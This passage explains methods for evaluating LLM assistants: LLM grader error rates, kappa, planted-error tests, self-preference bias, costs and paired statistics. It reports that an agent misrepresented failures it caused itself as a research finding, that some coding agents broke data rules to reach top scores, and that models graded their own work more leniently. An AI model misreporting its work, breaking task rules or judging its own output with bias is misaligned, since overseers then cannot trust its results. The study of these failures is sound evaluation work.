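For Model 1 this gives (0.76 − 0.20)/0.7, or 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two error rates from answers that people have also graded, and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. In one of its examples, where a is 10% and b is 30%, getting an interval 10 points wide takes about 200 human-graded answers.

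The firm could also skip the automated grader and use its 200 human grades directly. Lee and colleagues calculated that a grader with equal error rates has to be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can give a more precise result than the human grades alone. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot comparisons was good enough.

The correction can make a comparison less accurate when the grader's error rates differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B's true score was 4.8 points above Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points behind, and correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The factor 1 − a − b was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader barely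 distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A different correction, which used human-style labels for each model's own answers, got the order right but made Gemma's lead about three times too large.

### Agreement and kappa

To estimate a and b, the firm has a clerk grade 100 answers that the automated grader has also graded:

| | Clerk passes | Clerk fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 86 | 6 |
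| Grader fails | 4 | 4 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good. But a grader that passed everything would also agree with the clerk on 90. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader passes 92% of the answers and the clerk passes 90%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 82.8% of the answers (0.92 × 0.90) and both fail 0.8% (0.08 × 0.10), so they would agree on 83.6% by chance. They actually agree on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or only 0.39.

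The error rates are even more useful to the firm. The grader wrongly failed 4 of the 90 good answers (4%) but wrongly passed 6 of the 10 bad ones (60%). The factor 1 − a − b is about 0.36, so this grader would shrink a real gap of 20 points to about 7. Since the 60% comes from only ten answers, the clerk should grade more bad ones before anyone relies on that figure.

The sensible standard for a grader's kappa is the kappa between people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the automated grader agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71) and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), so the grader agreed with people about as well as another person would. GDPval's grader also came within five points of the human agreement rate, but that rate was only 71%, so coming close to it is less of an achievement.

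Correlation with human scores is a weaker test of a grader than agreement, because a grader can rank answers correctly and still score them far too low. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 graders. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also reached a human level of agreement, measured by kappa.

A low kappa can also come from unclear instructions. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.67 for a grader that checked nine fields in each reference. Without two of those fields, kappa was 0.84. In one of the two, the grader and the human differed in how they treated the preprint and published versions of a paper, which a clearer rule would probably fix.

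A grader that does well on one sample may fail on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reported 66% to 96% agreement between LLM judges and experts across 13 studies. In one task of checking medical concepts, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones.

### Planting errors

Altered answers make a good test because the evaluator knows exactly what is wrong with them. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, took one finished project about earthquakes, made seven copies with a different error in each, and had seven models grade every copy three times. These are some of the average marks:

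| Planted error | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Invented data, described as downloaded | 14% |
| Adjustment missing from the analysis but claimed in the paper | 90% |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 92% |
| Automated tests that check nothing | 92% |
| Wrong source named for the data | 93% |

Six graders gave the invented data zero, as the rubric required, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. The other errors lowered scores by 5 points at most. In the same study, a grader's marks for the same submission differed by almost 4 points on average between attempts, so most of these deductions are hard to distinguish from noise. Some of the errors deserve only a small deduction, but a wrong main result surely deserves more than 3 points.

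Rubrics in medical benchmarks can also miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a model's answers to questions from three benchmarks by inserting one error into each copy. The errors were of 13 types, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Clinicians who reviewed a sample thought that about 80% of the errors could change the diagnosis or treatment. The original and altered answers most often got the same rubric score. HealthBench's rubrics were the best of the three at telling them apart, scoring the original higher 59.9% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

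The rubrics were better at catching errors that their writers had expected, such as a wrong treatment. Wrong doses were among the hardest to catch, since nobody can list every wrong number in advance. Farrow and colleagues also tried a program that looks up each claim online. Where the rubric had given the original answer and the version with a planted error the same score, the program flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged something in 55% of the original answers. The program could be useful for choosing which answers a clinician should read, but not for scoring them.

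### Graders that favour their own answers

Testing a grader with planted errors doesn't show whether it treats all models alike. In Alexander's study, models scored their own final work about 9 points higher than the other graders did.

Clear criteria don't stop models from favoring their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins had models judge whether code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, correct in 97% of its verdicts. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to have judged that it would pass if GPT-5 had written the code. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' code. The bias may be because a model that misunderstood the problem when writing the code is likely to misunderstand it again when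 judging.

On HealthBench, where many of the criteria are subjective, this bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. In the formula, b is higher for the grader's own answers, so a comparison between the grader and another model can rank them in the wrong order.

Hiding the models' names hardly reduces a grader's bias towards its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every grader favoured its own answers even without names, and that showing the names made the bias slightly smaller. Taking the majority verdict of several graders from different developers works better, though Pombal and colleagues found that some bias remained. The firm is comparing only two models, so it can use a grader from a third developer, have a clerk check a sample of each model's answers, and calculate a separate error rate for each model.

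## Validity, cost and coverage of the sources compared

A firm that can afford 200 items has to decide how many to take from each source. The four sources differ in what their scores are good for, what a usable item costs and which cases they reach:

| Source | Validity | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Good if reviewers see only what the model sees; few comparisons with actual use | Highest per item | Whatever the experts know or can foresee |
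| Public records of work | Real problems, but graders may reject good answers and models may remember the solutions | Cheap to collect, expensive to check | Work that leaves a trace, including past accidents |
| Models and programs | Fairly safe for comparing versions of one system, weak for leading models | Lowest per item | Anything the makers specify, and nothing else |
| Usage logs | The best evidence of agreement with actual use | Cheap to collect, expensive to clean and rebuild | Common requests from current users |

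### Which items predict performance in use?

Photographs of coffee-stained receipts aren't necessarily more valid test items than typed receipts just because they look more realistic. To find out which are more valid, the firm could let several assistants work on its real books for a month and count how often the clerks had to correct each one. If scores on the typed receipts predicted those counts and scores on the photographs didn't, the typed receipts would be the better test for choosing an assistant.

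Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for all four sources on one target task. The closest evidence comes from logs. CursorBench's rankings matched measures from Cursor's live product better than public benchmarks did, and OpenAI's replayed conversations gave useful forecasts of how a new model would misbehave. But only a company with a log can easily run these checks. Logs may look best partly because nobody has tested the other sources in the same way.

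Realistic tasks don't necessarily show how well a model will do on other professional work. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and, like GDPval, has people compare a model's work with a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of the projects, compared with 47.6% for the best model in GDPval's first results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models do substantially better. The index covers different work from GDPval, including architecture, 3D design and video, so a buyer who used either score to judge the other kind of work would have been misled.

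By early 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval, but AI's effect on the economy was still modest. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks favour clean tasks with a definite end because their makers want to run them quickly and often. AI's modest economic effect is weak evidence for that argument, since adoption also depends on prices, habits and the law. Testing models on a particular employer's work would provide better evidence, and Epoch AI has done this with its own work.

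### A tie on benchmarks and a 17-point gap at work

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of its work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model attempted each task once, without human help.

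*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores models by the share of rubric items they meet, using the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean it was fine to automate the task. A model that scores 65% may have met the easy criteria and missed the hard ones, so the score doesn't mean it is two thirds of the way to automating the task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

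Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a second round from November, again with six models and grading by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. The table compares the two leading developers' models on Epoch AI's tasks and on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

| Model | Round | Benchmark index | Epoch AI's own tasks |
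|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

In November, two models that scored about the same on the index were 17 points apart on real work. If the two rounds are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra also improved on the benchmarks but not on Epoch AI's tasks.

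The sample is very small, though. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented but plausible figure). The standard error would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. With so few tasks, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.23 instead of 1.96, so the interval would extend about 17 points either side of the measured gap and barely exclude zero. The real uncertainty is larger, because tasks from the same area resemble each other.

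The models rank differently on GDPx, another set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. The research firm SemiAnalysis made them with 14 specialised data companies. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they consider it bad at software engineering. Epoch AI's study is therefore weak evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at professional work in general, but fairly good evidence that two models tied on a benchmark index can differ in how useful they are to a particular employer. An employer can test for such a difference cheaply with a dozen of its own tasks.

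### Estimating validity from scores alone

Evaluators without data from actual use can still check whether scores behave as measurements of an ability should. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns's master's thesis at the University of Oxford, uses the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. The sets cover skills such as tracking objects and spotting sarcasm, and all the scores date from before mid-March 2025.

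Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. That could reflect a shared reasoning ability, or just that bigger models do better at everything. When Kearns controlled for parameter count, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

Psychologists use *factor analysis* to find a few hidden abilities that would explain the correlations between many tests. A standard factor analysis of these scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation and was correlated with model size. An evaluator might call it "reasoning" when it was partly a measure of size. Kearns's alternative, in simplified form, is

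ability = w × log(size) + a part that size doesn't explain

score = an S-shaped function of the abilities, with an error specific to each set of questions

Here w measures how strongly an ability depends on size. The specific error accounts for oddities, such as confusing instructions in one set, that would otherwise distort the estimated abilities.

Three substantial abilities emerged from this model, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns attributes this result to separating size from ability, but a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the result is probably due mostly to the curve.

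Kearns also tested prediction by holding out each set of questions in turn, estimating the models' abilities from the other 18, and using these estimates with the lower 80% of scores on the held-out set to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The improvement over the existing method wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single set. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that scores on these questions predict scores on other questions of the same general kind.

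The approach could still help compare sources. If expert-written and generated receipts measure the same skill, one ability should explain most of the variation in models' scores on both, and the errors specific to each source should be small. Checking this would require results from far more models than a bookkeeping firm would test.

### What a usable item costs

Many drafts never become items, so the price of a draft is misleading. A better measure is

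cost per usable item = (drafting + checking) / share that survives

Suppose the firm moves on from single receipts to whole months of accounts, and pays accountants $100 an hour to write and check the items. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Source | Drafting | Checking | Share that survives | Cost per usable item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | $450 | $150 | 80% | $750.00 |
| Last year's accounts | $20 | $100 | 60% | $200.00 |
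| Program or model | $1 | $40 | 40% | $102.50 |
| Assistant's usage log | $25 | $100 | 50% | $250.00 |

Generated items are by far the cheapest, even though most drafts fail. They would cost more than the accountant's own items only if fewer than about 5.5% of drafts survived. Checking accounts for nearly all of their cost, so free drafts would save only $2.50 per item. A program that rejected half of the bad drafts, and no good ones, before the accountant read them would save $30 per item.

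The formula includes the cost of a full check for every draft, which is wrong for most logs. RealClawBench kept about one session in 390. If a person reviewed each session for $5, the search alone would cost $1,950 per item, compared with about $4 if a model did it for one cent per session. A very low survival rate is therefore affordable as long as rejection is automatic.

Cheap items may also be less informative. Suppose the accountant's items were as informative about a strong model as the "hard and sharp" item in the earlier example (information 1.00), and the generated items were only as informative as the "easy" item (0.10). The same amount of information would then cost $750 from the accountant and $1,025 from the program.

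Published cost figures for expert items are scarce. Epoch AI guesses that GDPval cost "likely millions of dollars". At two million, each of its 1,320 items would have cost about $1,500. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 for each public question, but that excludes the work of reviewers and of the many contributors who won no prize. FrontierCode's maintainers spent 40 hours on each task, which would cost $4,000 at an illustrative rate of $100 an hour. Gill and colleagues paid only about $4 to check each generated reading question. In one set, 88.7% of the questions were valid, so checking cost about $4.50 per valid question.

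### Running, grading and replacing items

The firm pays for an item once, but it pays again to run the item on each model it considers. On a benchmark of office tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that the price per task ranged from about $0.01 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $0.93 for Claude Fable 5. Brown (2026) reports in *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* that running 201 questions about a database company's own data cost $1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $52 with Claude Fable 5.1, whose accuracy was 11 percentage points higher. Long tasks cost far more; on CursorBench, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $48.11 per task.

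Attempting each of 200 items three times, for 600 attempts in total, would cost $6 at the lowest office-task price, $558 at the highest, and nearly $29,000 at CursorBench's price.

Human grading can cost more than either the items or the model. If an accountant needs 15 minutes per answer, grading those 600 attempts costs $15,000. Testing ten models then costs $150,000, as much as paying an accountant to write all 200 items. At about $45 an hour, the average wage implied by GDPval's task values, its 1,980 hour-long expert comparisons would cost roughly $90,000 per model. A firm that frequently tests models may therefore save more by finding a reliable automated grader than by finding cheaper items.

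Items also need replacing once they become too easy for models. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch AI's set because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If the firm replaces a quarter of its items each year, it will pay $37,500 for 50 new ones from the accountant or $5,125 for 50 generated ones. When models improve quickly on a set, this difference matters more than the initial price.

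### Common cases, rare losses and future uses

Coverage affects which model looks best. In the results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 came third overall and first in customer service but 20th of 28 on tasks in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Mistral Medium 3.5 came 18th overall but fourth on email. A firm that mostly needs help with email could reject a good candidate like Mistral because of its overall rank.

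Few sources of common cases are better than a random sample of logs or old records. The sample includes ordinary work in roughly the right proportions, without anyone having to remember to include it. Old records are better for tasks that users no longer give to the assistant, while logs preserve how people phrase their requests.

Rare but costly cases need a deliberate search. If a clerk reads 300 randomly chosen receipts and finds none that are fraudulent, the true share could still be as high as 1%, since a sample of 300 would then contain none about 5% of the time. If each missed fraud costs $5,000, a 1% rate puts an average of $50 at risk per receipt. If 10% of ordinary receipts lead to a mistake that costs $5 to correct, the average loss is 50 cents per receipt.

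An accountant who has seen such a fraud can write an item about it, and old records may contain frauds that somebody caught. A program can then vary the supplier, amount and date. Logs are less useful even when they contain the fraud, because the clerk and the assistant may both have missed it.

No logs or records exist for uses that don't exist yet, but experts can imagine such uses, developers can survey people about what they would want, and models can generate examples. Epoch AI describes how better AI can change the work itself. If a model learns to prepare good questions for a podcast, the difficult part becomes following up on the guest's answers during the recording. A test set built from last year's preparation notes would not cover that skill.

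Kan and colleagues chose fields for GDPx where they expected the most capable models to have the greatest effect, and deliberately left out government and real estate. That prediction is a reasonable basis for tracking the best models, but it can't be checked until people use those models for work in the chosen fields. Meanwhile, a property manager would learn little from the score because it doesn't cover real estate.

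### HealthBench: doctors' rubrics for partly generated conversations

The sources are easier to combine than the table at the start suggests, because different parts of one item can come from different places:

| Evaluation | Topic | Prompt and files | Standard for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Mostly doctors | Models, doctors and search queries | Doctors' rubrics |
| ShellBench | Usage log | Developers | Mostly developers' rubrics |
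| SLS-Bench | Public reports of outages | Model-written simulators | Model-written summaries |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software projects | Project code, with descriptions rewritten by people | Project tests |

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 different rubric criteria. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. Models generated some of the conversations from situations the doctors considered important. Others came from doctors trying to make models fail, or from questions people often type into search engines. The model being tested writes the next reply, and a rubric that a doctor wrote for that conversation lists what the reply should include or avoid.

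Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For example, a rubric for someone with chest pain might give 10 points for advising an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for recommending a long walk. A reply that did all three would earn 7 of the 15 available points, or 47%. Without negative points, a rubric couldn't penalise a reply for adding something dangerous to good advice.

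GPT-4.1 grades the replies, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. This agreement doesn't make the rubrics complete or the grader impartial, as Farrow et al. and Pombal et al. found.

At release, o3 scored 60% on HealthBench and GPT-4o scored 32%. OpenAI also published two smaller versions. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, each of which several doctors had agreed on. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that were difficult for the models of the time. o3 scored 32% on it, and GPT-5 later scored 46%. As in Humanity's Last Exam, selecting for difficulty may have raised the share of faulty items.

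This division of labour uses doctors where they matter most, because a model can easily write a worried parent's message but is much less reliable at deciding which omission would endanger the child. The generated conversations also avoid much of the privacy problem with real medical chats, but real patients may leave out different details or mention the important symptom only after several messages. A developer with a suitable log could test whether this matters by having doctors write rubrics for a random sample of real conversations and checking whether models rank in the same order as they do on the generated ones.

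### Choosing a mix

**A new product** has no log, and its developers may have few useful records. At the invented prices, the firm could begin with 40 items from an accountant ($30,000), 120 generated items ($12,300) and 40 from a short trial with its own clerks ($10,000), for a total of $52,300. Getting all 200 from the accountant would cost $150,000. The accountant's items also provide a check on the generated ones. If the candidate models rank differently on the two sets, the firm should find out why before trusting the generated items. As the log grows, real requests from it can replace the generated items.

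For **a mature product**, the firm could use 100 items from the log, 60 from its full records and 40 from an accountant, for $67,000. The accountant can concentrate on costly exceptions instead of adding ordinary cases. Generated items are still useful for quickly testing each change to the product, as long as the firm periodically checks that their results agree with those from the other items.

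**A rare dangerous capability**, such as breaking into a bank's payment system, requires a different mix of sources. Ordinary logs contain few serious attempts, and people planning a crime are unlikely to opt in to research. Public records of security flaws provide realistic targets, but the published attack may be in a model's training data. Security experts therefore have to build most of the items, using new targets that they keep private. Programs can check whether each attack worked.

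If a model fails all 50 such items, its true success rate on similar ones could still be about 6%. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can choose the target and keep trying. Testing thousands of generated variants of one attack would lower the figure for that attack, but evaluators would learn little about other attacks. They would do better to spend the money on a few dozen varied items and on experts who help the model as persistently as a real attacker would.

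## Using results to improve a model

The firm has chosen a model, built its bookkeeping assistant around it and doubled its test set to 400 items. The assistant passes 280 of them, or 70%, and the firm wants to raise that rate.

To begin a round of improvement, the firm reads the transcripts of the 120 failures and sorts them by cause. It then changes the prompt, a tool, the harness or the model itself, and runs the set again. It decides whether to keep the change, and adds any new kind of failure to the set before the next round.

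### Reading and counting failures

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar call the reading and sorting *error analysis*. They teach evaluation to engineers and product managers, and in their own projects error analysis and evaluation took 60% to 80% of development time.

Husain and Shankar's method starts with an expert who reads transcripts and writes a short note on the first thing that went wrong in each. Suppose the assistant misreads the date on a receipt, searches the wrong month and reports that no entry matches. The expert notes only the misread date, because it caused the other mistakes. After about 30 transcripts, a model can search for similar cases, and the expert accepts or rejects each one. Using the model earlier could influence what the expert notices. The expert groups the notes into categories, counts them, and keeps reading until new transcripts stop changing the categories.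 Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 transcripts.

They advise against writing a detailed rubric beforehand, since reviewers who are working through a list tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. The firm's expert might end up with these (invented) counts:

| What went wrong first | Failures | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Searched only the month printed on the receipt | 41 | Search tool |
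| Chose the nearest amount when no entry matched | 35 | Prompt, then training |
| Misread the receipt | 26 | Clearer photographs or another model |
| Missed that one payment covered several receipts | 18 | A tool that adds up combinations |

For agents that work in steps, Husain and Shankar suggest counting failures in a table, where each row is the last step that succeeded and each column is the first step that failed. In their example, 12 failures occurred between writing a database query and running it, and only two between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry. The developers would therefore look at the queries first.

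### Choosing what to change

Many failures happen because the prompt leaves out a preference, such as one for short answers, so Husain and Shankar fix the prompt before building anything that takes more work. They would switch models only if the error analysis suggested that the model was the cause.

Husain (2024), in *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, describes how Rechat, a company that makes software for estate agents, improved its assistant, Lucy, when prompt changes were no longer enough. Lucy's prompt had grown long and unwieldy, and fixing one failure kept causing others. Rechat built hundreds of small automated tests and updated them as users found new ways to make Lucy fail. It also fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and this removed many failures that prompt changes hadn't. Husain considers fine-tuning best for style, syntax and rules, while a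 model that lacks a fact needs a way to look it up.

A change can also raise the score for the wrong reason. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report a substantial gain by a newer model. The transcripts showed that the model habitually limited how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared. He would have missed the problem if he had read only the failures.

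Testing only the cases where a model should do something can cause a different problem. Anthropic warns that if a team only tests whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything. Anthropic's own web search test set therefore included questions that the model should answer from memory. If the firm adds receipts whose payments appear a month later, it should also add some that have no payment at all.

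### Hard items, regression items and held-out items

Anthropic separates capability sets from regression sets. A capability set contains tasks the agent still struggles with, so its pass rate should start low. A regression set contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop means that a change has broken something. When the agent passes nearly all of a capability set, those items can move to the regression set.

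Husain and Shankar, by contrast, would run items that always pass less often or retire them, particularly if a costly model does the grading, but would keep a cheap automatic check running on every change. They would still check for serious errors, such as a legal assistant disclosing confidential information, before each release, even if the check is expensive. This approach seems sensible for the firm, whose grader mostly compares two ledger entries.

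Developers often write new hard test items based on the current model's failures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that after an older set of test conversations became too easy, the company built a new set around cases that existing models weren't yet handling well. OpenAI notes that error rates on these conversations don't represent ordinary use.

Selecting failures also makes the old version look worse than it is. Suppose the assistant has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 borderline items, and fails about 50 of them in one run. If the firm turns those 50 into a new set, the old version's recorded score on it is zero, but it would pass about 25 on a second run. A new version that was no better would also pass about 25, and so would seem to have gained 50 percentage points. The firm therefore has to rerun the old version on the new set before comparing the two versions.

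The firm also needs a held-out set. Each time it uses the 400 items to choose a change, the assistant becomes a little more suited to those particular items. Husain and Shankar describe this risk for automated graders and recommend reserving 40% to 45% of the human-labelled examples for one final test. The firm could similarly set aside another 100 receipts that nobody reads until the changes to the assistant are finished.

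Those receipts should preferably be recent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts whether US flights will leave late. The agents could check their work on flights from 2006, and the researchers scored the result on a million other 2006 flights that the agents never saw. When the researchers used flights from 2007 instead, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code, a drop that a held-out set from the same year couldn't have revealed.

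### Should the test come before the feature?

Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes test items for a planned ability before the agent has it, then works until the agent passes. Husain and Shankar say "Generally no" to this approach because nobody can foresee how a language model will fail, and teams waste effort on errors that never occur. They make an exception for constraints where it is clear in advance what success looks like, such as never mentioning a competitor.

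Part of the disagreement may come from their different circumstances. Anthropic makes models, and often builds features that will work well only if models improve over the next few months. A set with a low pass rate quickly shows whether a new model is good enough for one of those features. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model gets less from such a set and usually has more urgent failures to fix. Anthropic also tells teams to base their first tasks on real failures, so the advice differs less in practice than the slogans suggest.

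The firm could reasonably write one test item in advance, to check that the assistant never changes the ledger without a clerk's approval, and take the rest from error analysis.

### Is a gain of three points real?

The firm tackles the largest group of failures by letting the assistant search the following month as well. The new version passes 292 of the 400 items, up from 280:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
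|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 262 | 18 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 90 |

The wider search found 30 payments that the old version had missed. But it returned more entries with similar amounts, and the assistant now picked the wrong one on 18 items.

The gain is 12 items, or 3 points. Because both versions took the same items, the firm can score each item by the difference between them: +1 if only the new version passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. If b items go to the new version alone and c to the old one alone, the standard error of the average difference is

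SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 30, c = 18 and n = 400, the standard error is √(48 − 0.36)/400, or about 1.7 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so the gain isn't clearly real. The result is similar if we treat the 48 items as tosses of a fair coin, which would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 18 about 11% of the time.

If the two versions had taken different sets of 400 items, the standard error would have been about 3.2 points, because one set might have been easier than the other. Miller gives the reason in terms of variance, the square of the standard error:

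variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large when the two versions tend to get the same items right and the same items wrong. Here their results match on 352 of the 400 items. Without pairing, the firm would need about 3.4 times as many items for the same precision, and collecting them costs far more than recording each item's result.

The gain may be real even though the results don't clearly show it. If the true gain is 3 points and the versions keep disagreeing at this rate, the firm needs about 1,040 items for an 80% chance of detecting it. The firm might reasonably keep the change on the present evidence if it costs nothing and the new mistakes are harmless, but it should read the 18 new failures first. If most of them are receipts with no matching entry, which the firm considers ten times as serious, the new version could be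 worse despite passing more items.

### Why agents need repeated runs

The same version can also get a different result on the same item. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports ten runs of each unchanged coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, with gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between an agent's best and worst runs. On one item, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded. The runs diverged even though the model was set to always choose the most likely next token, because small numerical differences in the computation can change which token that is.

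The firm can measure how much results vary between runs by running the old version twice. If the two runs disagree on 40 of the 400 items, most of the 48 disagreements between the old and new versions could also be due to chance. If the new version's results vary as much, running both versions five times and averaging each item's results would cut the standard error from 1.7 points to about 1.0. A gain of 3 points would then have a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5 points.

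Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar improvement on real data. Wang used the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting point. With one attempt per item, the gap between the models was 1.7 times its standard error, a ratio similar to the firm's. When Wang averaged the results over five successive stages of training, the gap was 3.5 times its standard error.

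Repeating each item reduces the uncertainty caused by variation in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty caused by the choice of items. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is evenly spread, making four attempts per item instead of one halves the variance of a model's score, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Some kinds of luck, such as an overloaded server or randomness in training, affect every item in a run at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two methods, each run once. The statistical test's result was correct for those two runs but couldn't establish that the methods differed. If the firm fine-tunes its model, it would have to repeat the training as well as the evaluation to find out whether the method works or the result was lucky.

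A few runs can easily mislead when the differences are small. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on the flight task. In comparisons based on three runs, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. But keeping the best of three attempts reliably yielded a better program, as long as the researchers first rejected attempts that broke the rules about data. Ten of the 312 runs broke those rules, including the seven with the highest scores. A developer can therefore pick a useful result from a few attempts without knowing which agent is better, but someone has to check how the top attempt got its score.

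### From evaluation to training

An evaluation can supply training examples as well as scores. Rechat's reviewers could correct Lucy's answers in the tool they used to read transcripts, and the corrected answers became fine-tuning data. Husain also suggests having a model generate requests and answers, then using the existing tests to discard the bad ones.

Evaluation and training are even more closely connected in *reinforcement learning*, where a model attempts a task and a training program adjusts the model according to a reward. An evaluation already has the prompt, environment and grader that this requires. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes software that trains agents to fix bugs, search the web and use everyday applications. Only the task specification changes between these kinds of task. For bug fixing, the agent gets a real bug report and has to make the project's tests pass, as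 in SWE-bench.

In a common version of the method, the model attempts each task several times. Suppose three of eight attempts pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.375, so each pass is 0.625 above average and each failure is 0.375 below. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the passing attempts and less likely to repeat those it made in the failing ones. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Tasks are therefore useful for training, as test items are informative, when the model solves them some of the time.

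A grader used for training has to be better than one used only for measurement. The firm's example grader passed 60% of wrong answers, so in training it would reward the assistant for most of its mistakes. Once the firm has trained the assistant on an item, a pass on that item is no longer good evidence of how the assistant will handle a new receipt.

### Did the gain carry over?

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, contains one of the clearer published tests of whether training on one set of tasks helps with others. DeepSeek generated artificial tasks that require an agent to use tools. An experimental DeepSeek model solved only 12% of them and the best closed models solved at most 62%, so all the models had plenty of room to improve.

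DeepSeek then took a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning and trained it on these tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, three tests of tool use that DeepSeek hadn't generated. A comparison model, which had reinforcement learning only on programming and search, did not improve on those three.

The result is good evidence that the gain went beyond the training tasks, because the scores come from other tests and the comparison model makes it unlikely that just any reinforcement learning would have produced it. It also suggests a limit, since practice at programming and search didn't carry over to general tool use. All three tests measure tool use, so the result doesn't show that the model got better at anything else or that users noticed.

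OpenAI's LifeVal scores can't show whether the gain carried over to new items or real use, because they come from the test items that guided the work. To find out, a developer can use held-out items of the same kind, then a benchmark from another organisation, and finally results from real users. A few unrelated tests are also useful, because training for one task can make a model worse at another.

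### When live results should overrule the score

An A/B test measures the real work that the offline items are meant to represent. If the firm's new version scores 3 points higher on those items but clerks have to correct it more often, the firm should normally trust the A/B test, provided it has enough data and the corrections reflect mistakes. It can then look for what the items don't measure. Perhaps the new version takes so long that clerks start typing before it finishes.

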